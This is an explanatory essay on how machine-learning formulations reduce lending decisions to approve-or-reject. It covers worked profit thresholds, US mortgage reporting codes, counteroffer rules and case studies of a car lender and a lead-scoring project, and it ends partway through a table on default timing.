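# The formalism trap: how yes-or-no problem formulations misrepresent lending and other decisions

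## How a loan application becomes a yes-or-no prediction

Problem formulation is the step of turning a real decision into a task that a computer can work on. In machine learning, where programs derive their rules from past data, a formulation consists of the actions the decision-maker can take, the quantity the program predicts, and the measure of success. Consumer lending is an old use of such predictions and a favourite example in research. A lender can vary a loan's amount, interest rate, repayment period, down payment and other conditions, but researchers often reduce the decision to a choice between "approve" and "reject".

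*Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst, boyd and colleagues, 2019) coined the term "formalism trap" for the mistake of treating a mathematical definition as the full meaning of a social concept such as fairness. By extension, the term also fits the mistake of treating a narrow formal problem, such as approve-or-reject, as the real decision. Following an application through the process helps show how someone could make that second mistake.

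### From past borrowers to a score

Large retail stores and finance companies began scoring credit applicants by formula in the late 1950s, according to the Federal Reserve Board's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring* (2007). The alternative was for a loan officer to read the file and make a judgment, a practice that remained for very large business loans.

The builder of a scoring model starts with records of past borrowers. Each record holds features, which are facts the lender knew at the time of the application (existing debts, late payments, the age of the oldest account), and a label, which is what happened afterwards. Lenders call a borrower who paid as agreed a "good" and one who defaulted a "bad". Most borrowers are goods, so the hard part is usually finding enough bads, and the Federal Reserve Board mentions a traditional minimum of 1,500. An algorithm then looks for the weights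 on the features that best separate the two groups. This fitting is called "training", the resulting formula is the model, and the quantity it estimates is the target variable. The builder then tests the model on a "hold-out" sample of borrowers left out of the training, because a formula can match the records that produced it and still do badly on new ones.

Chi and Birbil (2026), in *Learning an Interpretable Risk Scoring System for Maximizing Decision Net Benefit*, built a scorecard small enough to work through by hand from a public dataset of 150,000 borrowers. The label was whether a borrower fell at least 90 days behind on a payment within two years. The fitted scorecard uses five features. A borrower who uses all of her revolving credit (credit cards and the like) gets ten points, and proportionally fewer if she uses less. Any earlier delinquency adds nine points, and having eight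 or more open credit lines and loans adds one. Being 52 or older subtracts two points, and having a real estate loan subtracts one.

A 40-year-old who uses 60% of her credit limits and has nine open accounts, no mortgage and no late payments scores seven points. The predicted risk for anyone with nine points or fewer is 2.8%. A single past delinquency would raise her score to 16 points and her predicted risk to 26.8%.

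These percentages are useful only if the model is calibrated, which means that predicted risks match the rates at which the event occurs. Of every hundred borrowers with a predicted risk of 14%, about fourteen should end up seriously behind. Many commercial scores are not probabilities. The widely used FICO score, for example, runs from 300 to 850, with higher numbers for safer borrowers. According to FinRegLab's *Framework for Managing Machine Learning Models in Consumer Credit Underwriting* (2026), such a score ranks applicants against each other, while the chance of default at a given score changes with the economy. FinRegLab, a nonprofit that tests new data and technology in finance, wrote the framework with a group of large banks. Those banks are increasingly replacing older statistical formulas with more flexible machine-learning models. The newer models still estimate default risk,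 but they can detect, for instance, that a late payment on a card the customer hardly uses may be a weaker warning than one on a card she uses every day.

The lender turns an estimate into a decision by choosing a threshold, the cut-off at which the answer changes. FinRegLab gives the example of a lender that approves everyone with a credit score of 700 or more, rejects everyone below 600 and reviews those in between more closely. These cut-offs don't follow from the statistics. The Federal Reserve Board found no universal threshold for acceptable risk; each lender sets its own according to its business strategy.

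The word "prediction" tends to cover three things that Raji, Liu and colleagues (2026) distinguish in *Bridging Predictions and Interventions*: the risk estimate, the assessment (a category such as "high risk" that follows from a threshold) and the decision (what the organisation then does). In their lending example, the outcome is default within two years, while the decision includes both whether to approve the loan and at what interest rate. Much of the research on lending algorithms leaves out the interest rate.

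### Two actions and a threshold

In *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness*, Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2020) call the set of actions available to a decision-maker the decision space. They note that a loan officer decides whether to grant a loan and on what terms, but the literature on fairness in machine learning often reduces the decision space to granting or denying the loan. In their notation, the model turns an applicant's features v into a score ψ(v) that estimates the probability of repayment, and the lender grants the loan when the score meets or exceeds the threshold c, written ψ(v) ≥ c.

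This set-up is attractive because it simplifies analysis. With two actions and two outcomes, every case falls into one of four categories: the lender approves an applicant who repays, approves one who defaults, rejects one who would have repaid, or rejects one who would have defaulted. Researchers can assign a value to each category and compare error rates between groups. They can also prove that, for a certain class of values, a single threshold is the best possible rule.

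However, the proof assumes that the score is close to the true probability, that the lender can judge each case separately and at one moment in time, and that all mistakes of the same kind are equally bad. Two denials can be the same error in the four boxes, but Mitchell and colleagues point out that denying someone a loan for education will probably affect her life very differently from denying someone else a similar sum for a vacation home.

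Their more basic point is that fairness definitions can be used to test whether a lender distributes grants and denials fairly across a population, but not whether granting or denying loans on the available terms is acceptable. A lender whose only product is a one-month loan at a ruinous interest rate could approve men and women at identical rates, with identical error rates, and pass every test of this kind. The tests would never include the longer, lower-interest loan that Mitchell and colleagues suggest adding as an option.

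*Neural Pseudo-Label Optimism for the Bank Loan Problem* (Pacchiano, Singh and colleagues, 2021) gives the most compact version of the two-action problem. Applicants arrive one at a time, and the lender accepts or rejects each one. A rejection earns 0. An accepted loan earns +1 if the borrower repays and −1 if she does not. If q is the probability of repayment, accepting earns q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1 on average, which is positive exactly when q is above 1/2, so the same threshold of 1/2 applies to every applicant.

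Pacchiano and colleagues had good reason to keep the payoffs this simple, because they were studying a different problem. The lender only learns whether someone repays if she makes the loan. If her model wrongly marks a certain kind of applicant as risky, she rejects them all and never collects the evidence that would correct the model. Researchers call such one-sided data selective labels. *Hidden Tails* (2026) uses 2012 records of 390,644 applications to the online lender LendingClub, of which 53,367 became loans. For the other 337,277, about 86% of the total, nobody knows whether the applicant would have repaid.

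The same files contain a small clue that the real decision had more than two options. According to *Hidden Tails*, a rejected application shows the full amount requested, but the credit department may have reduced the amount shown on an issued loan. Some "accepted" applicants may therefore have received less than they asked for.

The two-action version is still common in new work. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) uses a score, a cut-off and an outcome visible only above the cut-off as a general template for loans, admissions, healthcare and criminal justice. *Simulating Eutopia* (Palit, Das and colleagues, 2026) models the consequences of lending much more fully than most work does. In its simulator, a repaid loan makes the borrower wealthier, and groups that are constantly rejected gradually stop applying. But the lender can only accept or reject the amount the applicant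 requested, at a constant interest rate. One exception is *AgentFairBench* (2026), a set of tests for discrimination by AI agents. It has the agent give both an approval decision and one of five interest-rate tiers, on the grounds that a qualified applicant can suffer from a worse rate even when she gets the loan.

### One application, worked through

A hypothetical applicant asks to borrow $10,000 at 15% interest, with principal and interest due at the end of a single period. The lender's model, which we assume is well calibrated, estimates a 20% chance that she will default. If she does, the lender recovers 30% of the principal and gets no interest.

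Write L for the principal, r for the interest rate, p for the probability of default and ρ for the share of the principal that the lender recovers. If the applicant repays, which happens with probability 1 − p, the lender gains the interest, rL = $1,500. If she defaults, the lender loses the part of the principal that it cannot recover, (1 − ρ)L = $7,000. So:

Expected profit = (1 − p)rL − p(1 − ρ)L

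= 0.80 × $1,500 − 0.20 × $7,000

= $1,200 − $1,400 = −$200

Rejecting her earns nothing and costs nothing, and zero is better than −$200. To find the default risk at which the lender would be indifferent, set the expected gain equal to the expected loss:

(1 − p)rL = p(1 − ρ)L

Both sides contain L, so it cancels. Collecting the terms in p gives r = p(r + 1 − ρ), and therefore:

Break-even default risk = r / (r + 1 − ρ) = 0.15 / 0.85 ≈ 17.6%

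The lender should approve applicants below 17.6% and reject those above it. This applicant, at 20%, gets a rejection.

The formula has the same structure as a general rule for decisions with two kinds of error, which *Decision-Aligned Evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) applies to credit approval customer by customer. The rule divides the cost of a false alarm by the sum of the costs of both errors. Here a false alarm means turning away someone who would have repaid, which costs the lender $1,500 in interest. A miss means lending to someone who defaults, which costs $7,000. Dividing $1,500 by $8,500 gives 17.6% again.

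This applicant's figures give different cut-offs depending on how the lender's loss on default is calculated. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) and Palit and colleagues use a similar profit formula but assume that the bank loses the entire loan. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (2024), a paper on training and evaluating credit-scoring models, assumes that the lender recovers a share of the combined principal and interest.

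| Payoffs | Break-even default risk | Decision at 20% risk |
|---|---|---|
| Gain 1 or lose 1 (Pacchiano and colleagues) | 50% | Approve |
| Interest, or loss of the whole loan (Palit and colleagues) | 13.0% | Reject |
| Interest, or recovery of 30% of principal (the example above) | 17.6% | Reject |
| Interest, or recovery of 30% of principal and interest (*Fighting Sampling Bias*) | 18.6% | Reject |

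The first row differs from the others because equal gains and losses imply a loan at 100% interest on which the lender recovers nothing after a default. That is fine for studying how a lender learns from one-sided data, but it would be a terrible guide for a bank deciding whom to lend to at 15%.

Valuing a rejection at zero is also an assumption. *Cost-Sensitive Evaluation for Binary Classifiers* (2025) describes a credit-scoring model in which a lender that rejects one applicant lends the money to another, assumed to be an average customer. If that other loan is expected to earn $300, our applicant's loan must be expected to earn more than that, and the cut-off drops from 17.6% to about 14.1%.

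The applicant is also fairly close to the approval threshold. At a default risk of 17%, the same loan would earn the lender an expected $55, so a model error of three percentage points is enough to change the decision. Chi and Birbil make the related point that a model can be well calibrated on average and still lead to poor decisions if its estimates are imprecise around the threshold in use.

These corrections don't change the offer, which in every row of the table is one $10,000 loan on fixed terms. The loan size L cancels only because the formula treats p as a fixed property of the applicant, as if she were equally likely to default on $10,000 and on $2,000. The cancellation therefore doesn't show that loan size is irrelevant. The calculation shows that this loan loses money on average, but not whether a different loan to her would make money.

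### What the formalism trap originally meant

Selbst and colleagues were writing about a different reduction, that of fairness to a mathematical definition. Computer scientists who wanted to build fair algorithms had produced many such definitions, and the paper lists the formalism trap as one of five ways this work loses sight of the society around the algorithm. As they define it, a designer falls into the trap by overlooking part of what a social idea like fairness means, which "can be procedural, contextual, and contestable" and which no formula can settle.

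Definitions of fairness can conflict, and mathematics cannot settle which one to use. Suppose that 80 of 100 applicants in group A would repay, and 50 of 100 in group B. A lender approves 90% of those who would repay and 20% of those who would not, in both groups. This meets one standard of fairness, that people who would repay should have the same chance of a loan whichever group they belong to. But the lender has approved 76 people in group A, of whom 72 repay (95%), and 55 in group B, of whom 45 repay (82%), so it fails another standard, that an approval should carry the same risk in both groups. Mitchell and colleagues review proofs that standards of these two types can hold together only in special cases, chiefly when the groups have equal repayment rates or when the predictions are perfect. Someone has to decide which standard matters more, and Selbst and colleagues argue that the reasons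 for that choice come from the social context.

The other, deeper problem is that perhaps no mathematical definition is a valid description of fairness. Selbst and colleagues give three reasons to think so.

Fairness depends partly on how a decision is made. An employer who fires someone because of her race breaks the law, while firing the same person for another reason may be legal, even though the outcome is identical. The law on disparate impact (neutral practices that burden a protected group without sufficient justification) also considers how an employer reached its decisions. Computer scientists often reduce this law to the "80% rule", a US guideline that compares the rates at which employers select people from different groups. In law, that comparison is only the first step. The employer may then show that its test is job-related and a business necessity, and the person suing may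 answer that the employer refused an equally effective alternative that discriminates less. Whether the employer did so cannot be determined from selection rates alone.

Fairness also depends on context. A lender that distinguishes between applicants by income is doing something very different from one that distinguishes by religion, and judging which distinctions are wrongful requires knowing the society where they are made. Fairness is contestable too, and legislatures, courts and campaigners keep changing what counts as discrimination. A programmer who fixes one definition in code takes a side in that dispute, often without any public process.

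Selbst and colleagues say that avoiding the formalism trap does not necessarily require giving up mathematical solutions. They borrow from the sociologist Trevor Pinch and the historian Wiebe Bijker, who studied how new technologies settle into a standard form. Different groups want a technology to solve different problems, and development stops when the groups with enough influence consider their problem solved. The remedy is to treat each definition of fairness as an answer to some group's problem, and to ask which group that is and who had no say. Selbst and colleagues worry that designers will agree a system is fair simply because it contains a fairness formula.

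All of this concerns the meaning of fairness, so applying "formalism trap" to a missing loan offer extends the term. It also draws on what Selbst and colleagues call the framing trap, the failure to model the whole system in which a standard such as fairness is supposed to hold. More mathematics will not settle what a contested idea such as fairness means, but it can often help with a missing action, because someone can add the offer to the list of options, estimate how it would turn out and compare it with the rest.

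Testing tends to reveal ordinary modelling errors but can miss the extended version, even though a sceptic could fairly call that a modelling error too. If the model had underestimated our applicant's default risk, comparing its predictions with outcomes for similar borrowers could reveal the mistake. But if the lender has left out a profitable smaller loan, the default predictions can still be accurate and perfectly calibrated, with equal error rates across groups, and pointing out the omission would not change any of those figures.

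## List the actions a lender can take

Checking a model's predictions won't reveal a missing offer, so someone has to look for it before building the model. A blank loan contract is a good place to start, because the lender can vary each term. *Comment for 1002.2*, official guidance from the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, gives four examples of terms: interest rate, repayment period, collateral (property that the lender can take after a default) and down payment. The loan amount is a fifth. The lender can also ask for a co-signer, who becomes liable for the debt too. Other actions come before the contract, such as asking for more information, or long after it, such as easing the payments of a borrower in trouble.

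| Action | What it changes | Example for an applicant who wants $10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | How much the lender has at risk | Lend $6,000 |
| Interest rate | What the lender earns if she repays | Charge 18% instead of 15% |
| Repayment period | The size of each payment | Allow two years instead of one |
| Down payment | How much of her own money goes into the purchase | Have her pay the first $1,000 |
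| Collateral | What the lender can recover after a default | Take her car as security |
| Co-signer | Who owes the debt | Have her sister sign too |
| Request for information | What the lender knows | Ask for recent pay slips |
| Referral | Who decides | Give the file to a loan officer |
| Later relief | What happens if she falls behind | Reduce her payments for three months |
| Rejection | Whether there is a loan | Lend nothing |

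A lender that won't lend on the terms requested can make a counteroffer with different terms. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act* gives as examples a higher down payment on a mortgage and a shorter repayment period on a used-car loan.

The terms also combine, so five amounts, four interest rates and three repayment periods already make 60 different offers. Nobody needs to evaluate all 60, but whoever shortens the list should write down the reason for each cut. A legal cap on interest is a good reason to drop a loan at 40% interest. If an offer is dropped because the software has no field for a down payment, it's worth asking what adding one would cost.

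A longer list of actions could let the lender avoid an expected loss on the hypothetical applicant from the previous section. Her $10,000 loan at 15% lost the lender $200 on average, given a 20% risk of default and a 30% recovery. If she pledged collateral that raised the recovery to 50%, a default would cost the lender $5,000 instead of $7,000, and the expected profit would be $1,200 − $1,000 = $200. Without collateral, the lender would break even at an interest rate of 17.5%. Both calculations assume that her default risk stays at 20%, but the higher rate would probably raise it by making the loan harder to repay.

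The rows that aren't loan terms are easy to forget. The CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications* lets a lender that needs more information send the applicant a written notice of what is missing, with a reasonable deadline. The same rules cover lenders that use a score to decide the clear cases and have a person judge those in a "gray band." Later relief may come years after the approval, so a formulation that ends with the approval leaves it out. Yet relief affects the outcome that the model predicts, because a borrower who would default on the original schedule may manage an easier one.

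### What the applicant can do

A lender's offer becomes a loan only if the applicant accepts it. She may instead decline it, ignore it, withdraw her application or borrow from someone else. In the simplest research models, such as that of Pacchiano and colleagues, every approval becomes a loan. In practice, if half the applicants offered a loan that would earn the lender $200 go elsewhere, each offer is worth only $100 on average. An applicant who shops around may also lose the first offer, because US rules don't require a lender to keep a counteroffer open for any particular period.

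Applying to several lenders also complicates the data. The CFPB's *§ 1003.4 Compilation of reportable data*, which explains how mortgage lenders should report their decisions, gives an example in which three lenders decide on one person's application. One makes the loan, another denies it, and the third approves a loan that the applicant doesn't take. All three report what they did, so the data show three different outcomes for one person's search for a single mortgage.

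### Signs that the list is too short

Past loans are the easiest place to look for these actions. If approved loans have different interest rates or run for different periods, someone chose those terms, and a model that only approves or rejects leaves out that choice. Borrowers may also have received a different amount from the one they requested, as some LendingClub borrowers in *Hidden Tails* probably did.

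A lender's letters to applicants can show which actions it takes. The CFPB's *Sample Form C-4* (2022) is a template for telling an applicant that the lender can't offer credit on the terms she requested, with a space for the terms it can offer. A lender that sends many such letters is making counteroffers, even if its model has only two outputs.

Staff may know of actions that aren't recorded in any file. A lender can ask its loan officers what they do when an applicant just misses the cut-off. If they suggest a smaller loan, that option belongs on the list. It can also ask people who turned down an approval, since they may have found terms elsewhere that the lender never considered.

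These checks mostly find actions that someone has already tried. A term that never varies in the files may be fixed by law, or nobody may have thought of changing it. Sometimes the lender did vary the terms, but the records no longer show it.

### How offers disappear from mortgage records

US mortgage data are a well-documented example. Under the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act (HMDA), lenders report the applications they handle. Researchers use the data heavily to study discrimination. Each entry has a code for the "action taken". OMB.report's *HMDA Reporting, Recordkeeping and Disclosure requirement* lists eight codes, and the CFPB explains when each one applies.

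| Code | Action taken | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Loan originated | The lender approved the application and made the loan, possibly on terms from a counteroffer |
| 2 | Approved but not accepted | The applicant didn't take the loan, or a routine closing condition failed |
| 3 | Application denied | The lender refused, the applicant didn't take a counteroffer, or she didn't meet a condition about her creditworthiness |
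| 4 | Application withdrawn | The applicant pulled out before a decision, or before meeting such a condition |
| 5 | File closed for incompleteness | The applicant didn't answer a written request for information |
| 6 | Loan purchased | The lender bought a loan that it had not approved beforehand |
| 7 | Preapproval request denied | The lender refused to commit to a loan in advance |
| 8 | Preapproval approved but not accepted | The lender made that commitment, but no loan followed |

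There is no code for a counteroffer. If the applicant agrees to go ahead with it, the lender reports whatever happens next on the new terms. If she declines or doesn't reply, the lender reports a denial on the terms she originally requested.

Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla each ask for a $200,000 mortgage. The lender refuses Ana outright. It offers $160,000 to Ben, who declines, and to Carla, who accepts. The lender reports Ana's and Ben's applications as denied requests for $200,000, although Ben could have had a mortgage. It reports Carla's as a loan of $160,000, as if she had asked for that amount.

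How a conditional approval is recorded depends on the condition. The CFPB treats a demand for a higher down payment as a counteroffer, so a buyer who can't raise the money counts as denied. A termite inspection is a routine closing condition, so if the house fails it and the sale falls through, the buyer counts as approved. Lenders can also choose how to record some refusals. If they have sent the required notices and refuse an application because information is missing, they may report either an incomplete file or a denial.

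These codes are a reasonable summary for HMDA's purpose of showing whether lenders are serving their communities. They become a problem when someone treats them as a complete list of what lenders did. Small-business lending data will have a similar gap. A 2023 rule would have required lenders to report prices and reasons for denial, but the CFPB's 2026 final rule drops both, according to the ABA Banking Journal (2026). The CFPB argued that an expansive rule could disrupt small-business lending.

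### When an offer counts as a refusal

Under Regulation B, which implements the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender's duty to explain its decision to an applicant depends on whether it took "adverse action". For a new application, the CFPB's text defines this as refusing credit "in substantially the amount or on substantially the terms requested", unless the lender makes a counteroffer and the applicant accepts or uses it.

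The label therefore depends partly on what the applicant does. If she asks for $10,000 and the lender offers $6,000, the lender has taken adverse action if she rejects the offer, but not if she accepts it. A refusal because the lender doesn't offer the interest rate, repayment period, collateral or down payment she wants is also adverse action, unless she accepts a counteroffer. A refusal because the lender doesn't offer that type of credit is not adverse action. Forbearance (temporary relief) on an account already in arrears isn't adverse action either, but it still belongs on a list of actions.

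The rules on notices come closer to a full list of the lender's actions than the mortgage codes do. The lender has 30 days after receiving a complete application to tell the applicant that it has approved the application, is making a counteroffer or has taken adverse action. If she doesn't accept a counteroffer, the lender has 90 days from making it to send a notice of adverse action. That notice must give specific reasons or tell her that she can ask for them, and a score below the cut-off is not a sufficient reason. The lender can also combine the counteroffer with the notice of adverse action, as in Sample Form C-4, and so refuse the original request and make a new offer in one letter.

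The CFPB amended Regulation B (*12 CFR Part 1002*) in April 2026, mainly changing its rules on discrimination, including those on disparate impact. The amended commentary keeps the exception for accepted counteroffers.

### Training models on approvals and denials

The missing counteroffers affect research that uses the mortgage codes as labels. A recent example is the search for "less discriminatory algorithms", which starts from the observation that models can be about equally accurate but turn down different numbers of people from a disadvantaged group. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Samad, Akinwumi et al., 2025) compares five common types of model, trained on 2021 HMDA data, on accuracy and on outcomes for Black applicants.

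Samad and colleagues code loans made, loans purchased and unaccepted approvals as "approved", and denied applications and denied preapproval requests as "denied". Withdrawn and incomplete applications belong to neither category. They also chart average loan amounts and interest rates by race, using the HMDA files, but their models predict only approval or denial.

Public HMDA data don't show who repaid. Following an earlier study by Lee and Floridi, Samad and colleagues assume that everyone lenders approved would repay in full and everyone they denied would default. Under the reporting rules, Ben counts as denied because he turned down a $160,000 mortgage, so the study would treat him as a defaulter, even if he turned it down because another lender offered him the full $200,000.

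The study also assumes "uniform loan terms", meaning that amounts, interest rates, repayment periods and other conditions don't differ by race. A single imaginary lender ranks applicants by predicted chance of repayment and makes loans until they total $1 billion. The study values a loan at the total repayment multiplied by the model's accuracy and subtracts nothing for losses.

Under these assumptions, a random forest (a model that combines many decision trees) produced the highest expected loan value without data on race, but denied more Black applicants. Naive Bayes, a simpler model, had the lowest denial rate for Black applicants when it included race. Samad and colleagues acknowledge that uniform terms and all-or-nothing repayment may not capture real lending, and they call their findings a foundation for further work.

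The results do support their main point, that the type of model can matter for fairness and that comparing types is an easy first step. But "accuracy" here means agreement with lenders' past decisions, which were used as the labels. The comparison can't show whether a smaller loan or a different down payment would have let a lender accept more Black applicants, because the models' possible outputs didn't include such offers.

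### A car lender that used scores to set terms

A US car-finance company shows what a lender can do with a credit score besides approve or reject applicants. *The Impact of Information Technology on Consumer Lending* (Einav, Jenkins and Levin, 2009) studies the company's adoption of credit scoring at the end of June 2001.

Its customers would struggle to get an ordinary car loan. The average applicant's household income was about $28,000, most applicants had FICO scores below 600, and fewer than 40% of loans were repaid in full. Before the change, the company didn't look at credit histories. Dealership staff asked about income and debts, and every buyer had to pay at least $600 down. Afterwards, the applicant's score determined the minimum down payment, which stayed the same or fell slightly for safer applicants and rose to as much as $1,500 for the riskiest. Customers with better scores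 could also finance newer, more expensive cars.

The interest rate barely depended on the score. It averaged nearly 30% a year, at or close to the legal cap in each state. A list of this lender's possible actions would have included the interest rate, but with few options for it, so the lender could mainly vary the down payment and the car.

Einav and colleagues compared 2000 with the twelve months from July 2001. They left out the first half of 2001, when the company was already using a simple income rule to set down payments. Applicants in 2000 had no scores, so the researchers sorted people from both periods into low, medium and high risk by income and debt-to-income ratio. They chose the groups to match the company's later ratings as closely as possible, then measured how results had changed within each group. They calculated profit as the down payment, loan payments and any money recovered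 after a default, minus the cost of the car.

| | Low risk in 2000 | Change | High risk in 2000 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants who bought a car | 57.3% | −0.4 points | 23.5% | −11.6 points |
| Average down payment | $762 | +$234 | $746 | +$309 |
| Average car price | $8,703 | +$1,125 | $7,851 | +$653 |
| Buyers who defaulted | 61.9% | −2.5 points | 70.4% | −8.0 points |
| Profit per loan | $2,267 | +$1,059 | $1,331 | +$1,205 |
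| Profit per applicant | $1,300 | +$595 | $313 | −$11 |

Profit per loan rose by roughly $1,000 in every group, but for different reasons. For high-risk applicants, the likely cause was the larger down payment. Other work on the same lender found that each extra $100 of required down payment cut the chance of a purchase by two to three percentage points. Raising the requirement from $600 to $1,000 should therefore have cut it by 8 to 12 points, and the actual fall was 11.6. Buyers who could barely afford the minimum tended to be the worst risks. With fewer of them, defaults fell, and the average high-risk borrower paid back about $1,000 more.

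Low-risk applicants bought cars about as often as before, but they took out larger loans for better cars. The company also raised its markups, charging these customers $1,125 more on average while its costs rose by $431. These borrowers' default rate hardly changed, so at nearly 30% interest the larger loans brought in much more money.

An approve-or-reject model could not represent this gain, because these customers were getting loans anyway. Einav and colleagues estimate that the gain was about as large as the one from screening out high risks. A cut-off could have done some of that screening, but it would also have turned away the roughly 12% of high-risk applicants who made the larger down payment and bought a car. The company made about $2,500 on each of those loans, before handling costs, which it estimated at around $1,000.

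The results also depend on what one counts. Profit per high-risk loan rose by $1,205, but profit per high-risk applicant barely changed, because the company made about half as many loans per applicant. After subtracting handling costs, the gain was $105 per applicant. These figures don't measure whether customers were better off. After the change, about 59% of low-risk buyers still defaulted, now on more expensive cars.

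A before-and-after comparison can include the effects of changes other than the score. Average local unemployment in the year after an application rose from 3.7% to 5.6%, but that should have made repayment worse, and adjusting for local conditions increases the estimated gain to $1,430 per low-risk loan and $1,277 per high-risk loan. Profit per loan also rose at every dealership, so a purely local cause is unlikely. Einav and colleagues still can't rule out an unobserved change across the whole company.

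The study also can't isolate the value of a longer list of actions. The company introduced both the scores and the varying down payments between the two periods that Einav and colleagues compare, so the $1,000 combines both effects. The comparison doesn't show how much the company would have earned by using the scores only to approve or reject applicants.

The 2009 draft found little evidence that profits at different dealerships had become more alike. The version published in 2013, *The impact of credit scoring on consumer lending*, concludes that they had, and that the score may have replaced local information that was better at some dealerships than others. That fits how the company worked before 2001, when staff used their own judgment to match customers to cars. A list of the lender's actions based only on head office's rules, which set a uniform $600 minimum, would have left out the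 choice of car.

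## Choose what the model predicts

To compare possible offers, a lender has to predict how each would turn out, so someone has to turn the lender's goal into a target variable. If nobody has recorded the quantity the lender cares about, the model has to predict a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for it.

Passi and Barocas (2019), in *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, give an example from hiring. An employer wants "good" sales staff, which might mean personable ones. It has sales figures but no measure of how personable people are, so it trains the model to predict sales.

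### Why the target can matter more than the algorithm

Statisticians and computer scientists have invented many algorithms for sorting cases into classes such as "good" and "bad". Hand (2006) argued in *Classifier Technology and the Illusion of Progress* that the practical gains were smaller than they looked. On ten randomly selected datasets, he compared the best published result he could find with linear discriminant analysis, one of the oldest and simplest methods. The simple method achieved at least 85% of the best method's improvement over always guessing the most common class. On one dataset, guessing was wrong 35% of the time, the simple method 22% and the best method 20%.

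The definition of the classes is often arbitrary. Lenders commonly count a borrower as defaulting once she is three months behind, but Hand notes that four months might be more useful if the economy changed. He also quotes a definition under which a "good" credit card customer has had the account for at least ten months, used it in six of the last ten, spent more than $50 in at least three of the last 24, and been 30 days late no more than once in those 24 months. Someone who always pays on time but hardly uses her card isn't "good" by this definition, presumably because she earns the lender little.

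None of Hand's ten datasets was about lending, and newer algorithms may have a bigger advantage than those of 2006 had. But a better algorithm only predicts the chosen target more accurately, so it can't make up for a bad choice of target.

### How "good leads" became a credit score above 500

Passi and Barocas watched a company change what its model would predict as it ran into problems with its data. One of them worked as a data scientist at "DataVector", a large US e-commerce and media company, from June to November 2017. Its subsidiary "CarCorp" (both names are pseudonyms) collected the details of people who wanted to finance a car but had low credit scores or short credit histories, and sold these leads to car dealers. CarCorp's project manager wanted to improve the leads so that dealers would keep buying them.

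Staff disagreed about what "quality" meant. Some thought it depended on the person's salary, others on whether the dealer had the car she wanted. But they agreed that a good lead brought the dealer business, and they narrowed this to whether the dealer could finance her purchase. Dealers had different approval rules, so someone turned down by one dealer might get financing from another. The task became matching each person with the dealers most likely to finance her.

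For that, the data scientists needed to know whom each dealer had approved in the past. CarCorp processed nearly two million leads in 2017, but dealers had little incentive to share their decisions, and few did. The data scientists advised CarCorp to invest in collecting this information. Meanwhile, they and the business staff looked for something they could predict with the existing data.

They turned to credit scores, which dealers rely on heavily in their decisions. CarCorp had approximate scores for about a tenth of its leads, and using them had improved its predictions of who could get financing. US law prevented it from getting exact scores from the credit bureaus without each person's consent. The business staff hoped that machine learning could predict scores for the remaining leads.

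The approximate scores were ranges, and CarCorp's suppliers divided the scale differently. For example, one might use 476–525 and 526–575, and another 451–500 and 501–550. The business analysts then suggested that the data scientist, "Alex", simply sort people into two groups, below 500 and above it, because market research and industry wisdom indicated that a score above 500 greatly improved a person's chances of approval.

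| Version of the goal | Why staff chose it | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Better leads | Satisfied dealers would keep buying | Staff disagreed about what "better" meant |
| People whom a particular dealer would finance | Everyone agreed that a good lead brings the dealer business | Few dealers shared their decisions |
| People with a credit score above 500 | CarCorp had some scores, and dealers cared about them | Dealers differ, and many recorded ranges included scores on both sides of 500 |

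Passi and Barocas call this a chain of proxies. The score stood in for the dealer's decision, which stood in for whether the person could get financing, which stood in for the quality of the lead.

### Why the project stopped

A person listed at 451–500 belonged in the lower group and one listed at 501–550 in the upper group. But the range 476–525 included scores from both groups, and a great many people were in it. People with scores of 480 and 520 had the same entry in CarCorp's records, so Alex had no correct label for either to train a model on. Mistakes here mattered especially because the aim was to find people just above the cut-off. Alex tried many ways to separate the people in this range, but his best models did only slightly better than a coin flip. CarCorp also knew too few other facts about them to tell them apart.

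Adding free tax data by zip code didn't help. The team considered buying data from the credit bureau Experian, but Alex couldn't tell whether it would be useful without seeing it, and they decided against it. Two months later, the company halted the project.

Alex blamed the data. Ron, a business analyst, thought his colleagues had expected "magic" and the problem was too hard. Almost everyone in CarCorp's files had bad credit, he said, and the company couldn't record the thousands of possible reasons for it, such as a divorce or a gambling problem. He believed a model could distinguish a score of 750 from one of 450, but not one low score from another.

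As Passi and Barocas point out, Ron was explaining why credit scores were hard to predict, although the original goal was to find good leads for dealers. He no longer mentioned the missing records of dealers' decisions, which were why the team had turned to credit scores.

The two versions of the task would also have affected applicants differently. Matching would have given almost everyone a chance with some dealer, while the cut-off would have excluded people with scores below 500 whom some dealers might have financed. But a matching model would have learned any prejudices in the dealers' past decisions, and a single cut-off might have led dealers to consider people they used to overlook. Passi and Barocas don't think either version is obviously fairer. The staff never explicitly debated which was fairer, and changed the target because of missing data and cost.

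Passi and Barocas draw on more than 50 interviews and 400 pages of notes to show in detail how and why the target changed. They saw similar patterns in other projects at DataVector but picked this one because the changes were especially easy to see. They studied one company for six months, so they can't tell how common such changes are elsewhere, or whether the matching version would have worked with better data.

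Data scientists in education and healthcare describe similar compromises. Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 of them for *Measurement as Bricolage*. Most started with the data they had and adjusted the target until it was workable. One, who wanted to predict complications of diabetes, switched from heart problems to kidney problems because heart problems were too hard to predict.

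The interviewees weighed a target's validity (whether it measures what it should) against its predictability, simplicity, cost and how easily it could be used elsewhere. Several had strict minimums for predictive accuracy but were flexible about validity. Guerdan and colleagues suggest this is because accuracy can be summarized in a single number, while judging validity takes several kinds of evidence.

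### Two defaults with very different costs

A lender has an advantage over CarCorp because it can see its own borrowers' payments. It still has to decide which fact about those payments to predict.

Suppose Dina and Elena each borrow $10,000 at 15% a year, to be repaid in 36 monthly payments of $346.65. Each has a 20% chance of defaulting, in which case Dina would stop paying in month 3 and Elena in month 30. After a default, the lender recovers 30% of the principal that the borrower still owes.

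| | Dina stops paying in month 3 | Elena stops paying in month 30 | Either repays in full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total of monthly payments | $693 | $10,053 | $12,480 |
| Principal still owed | $9,554 | $2,310 | $0 |
| Lender recovers | $2,866 | $693 | – |
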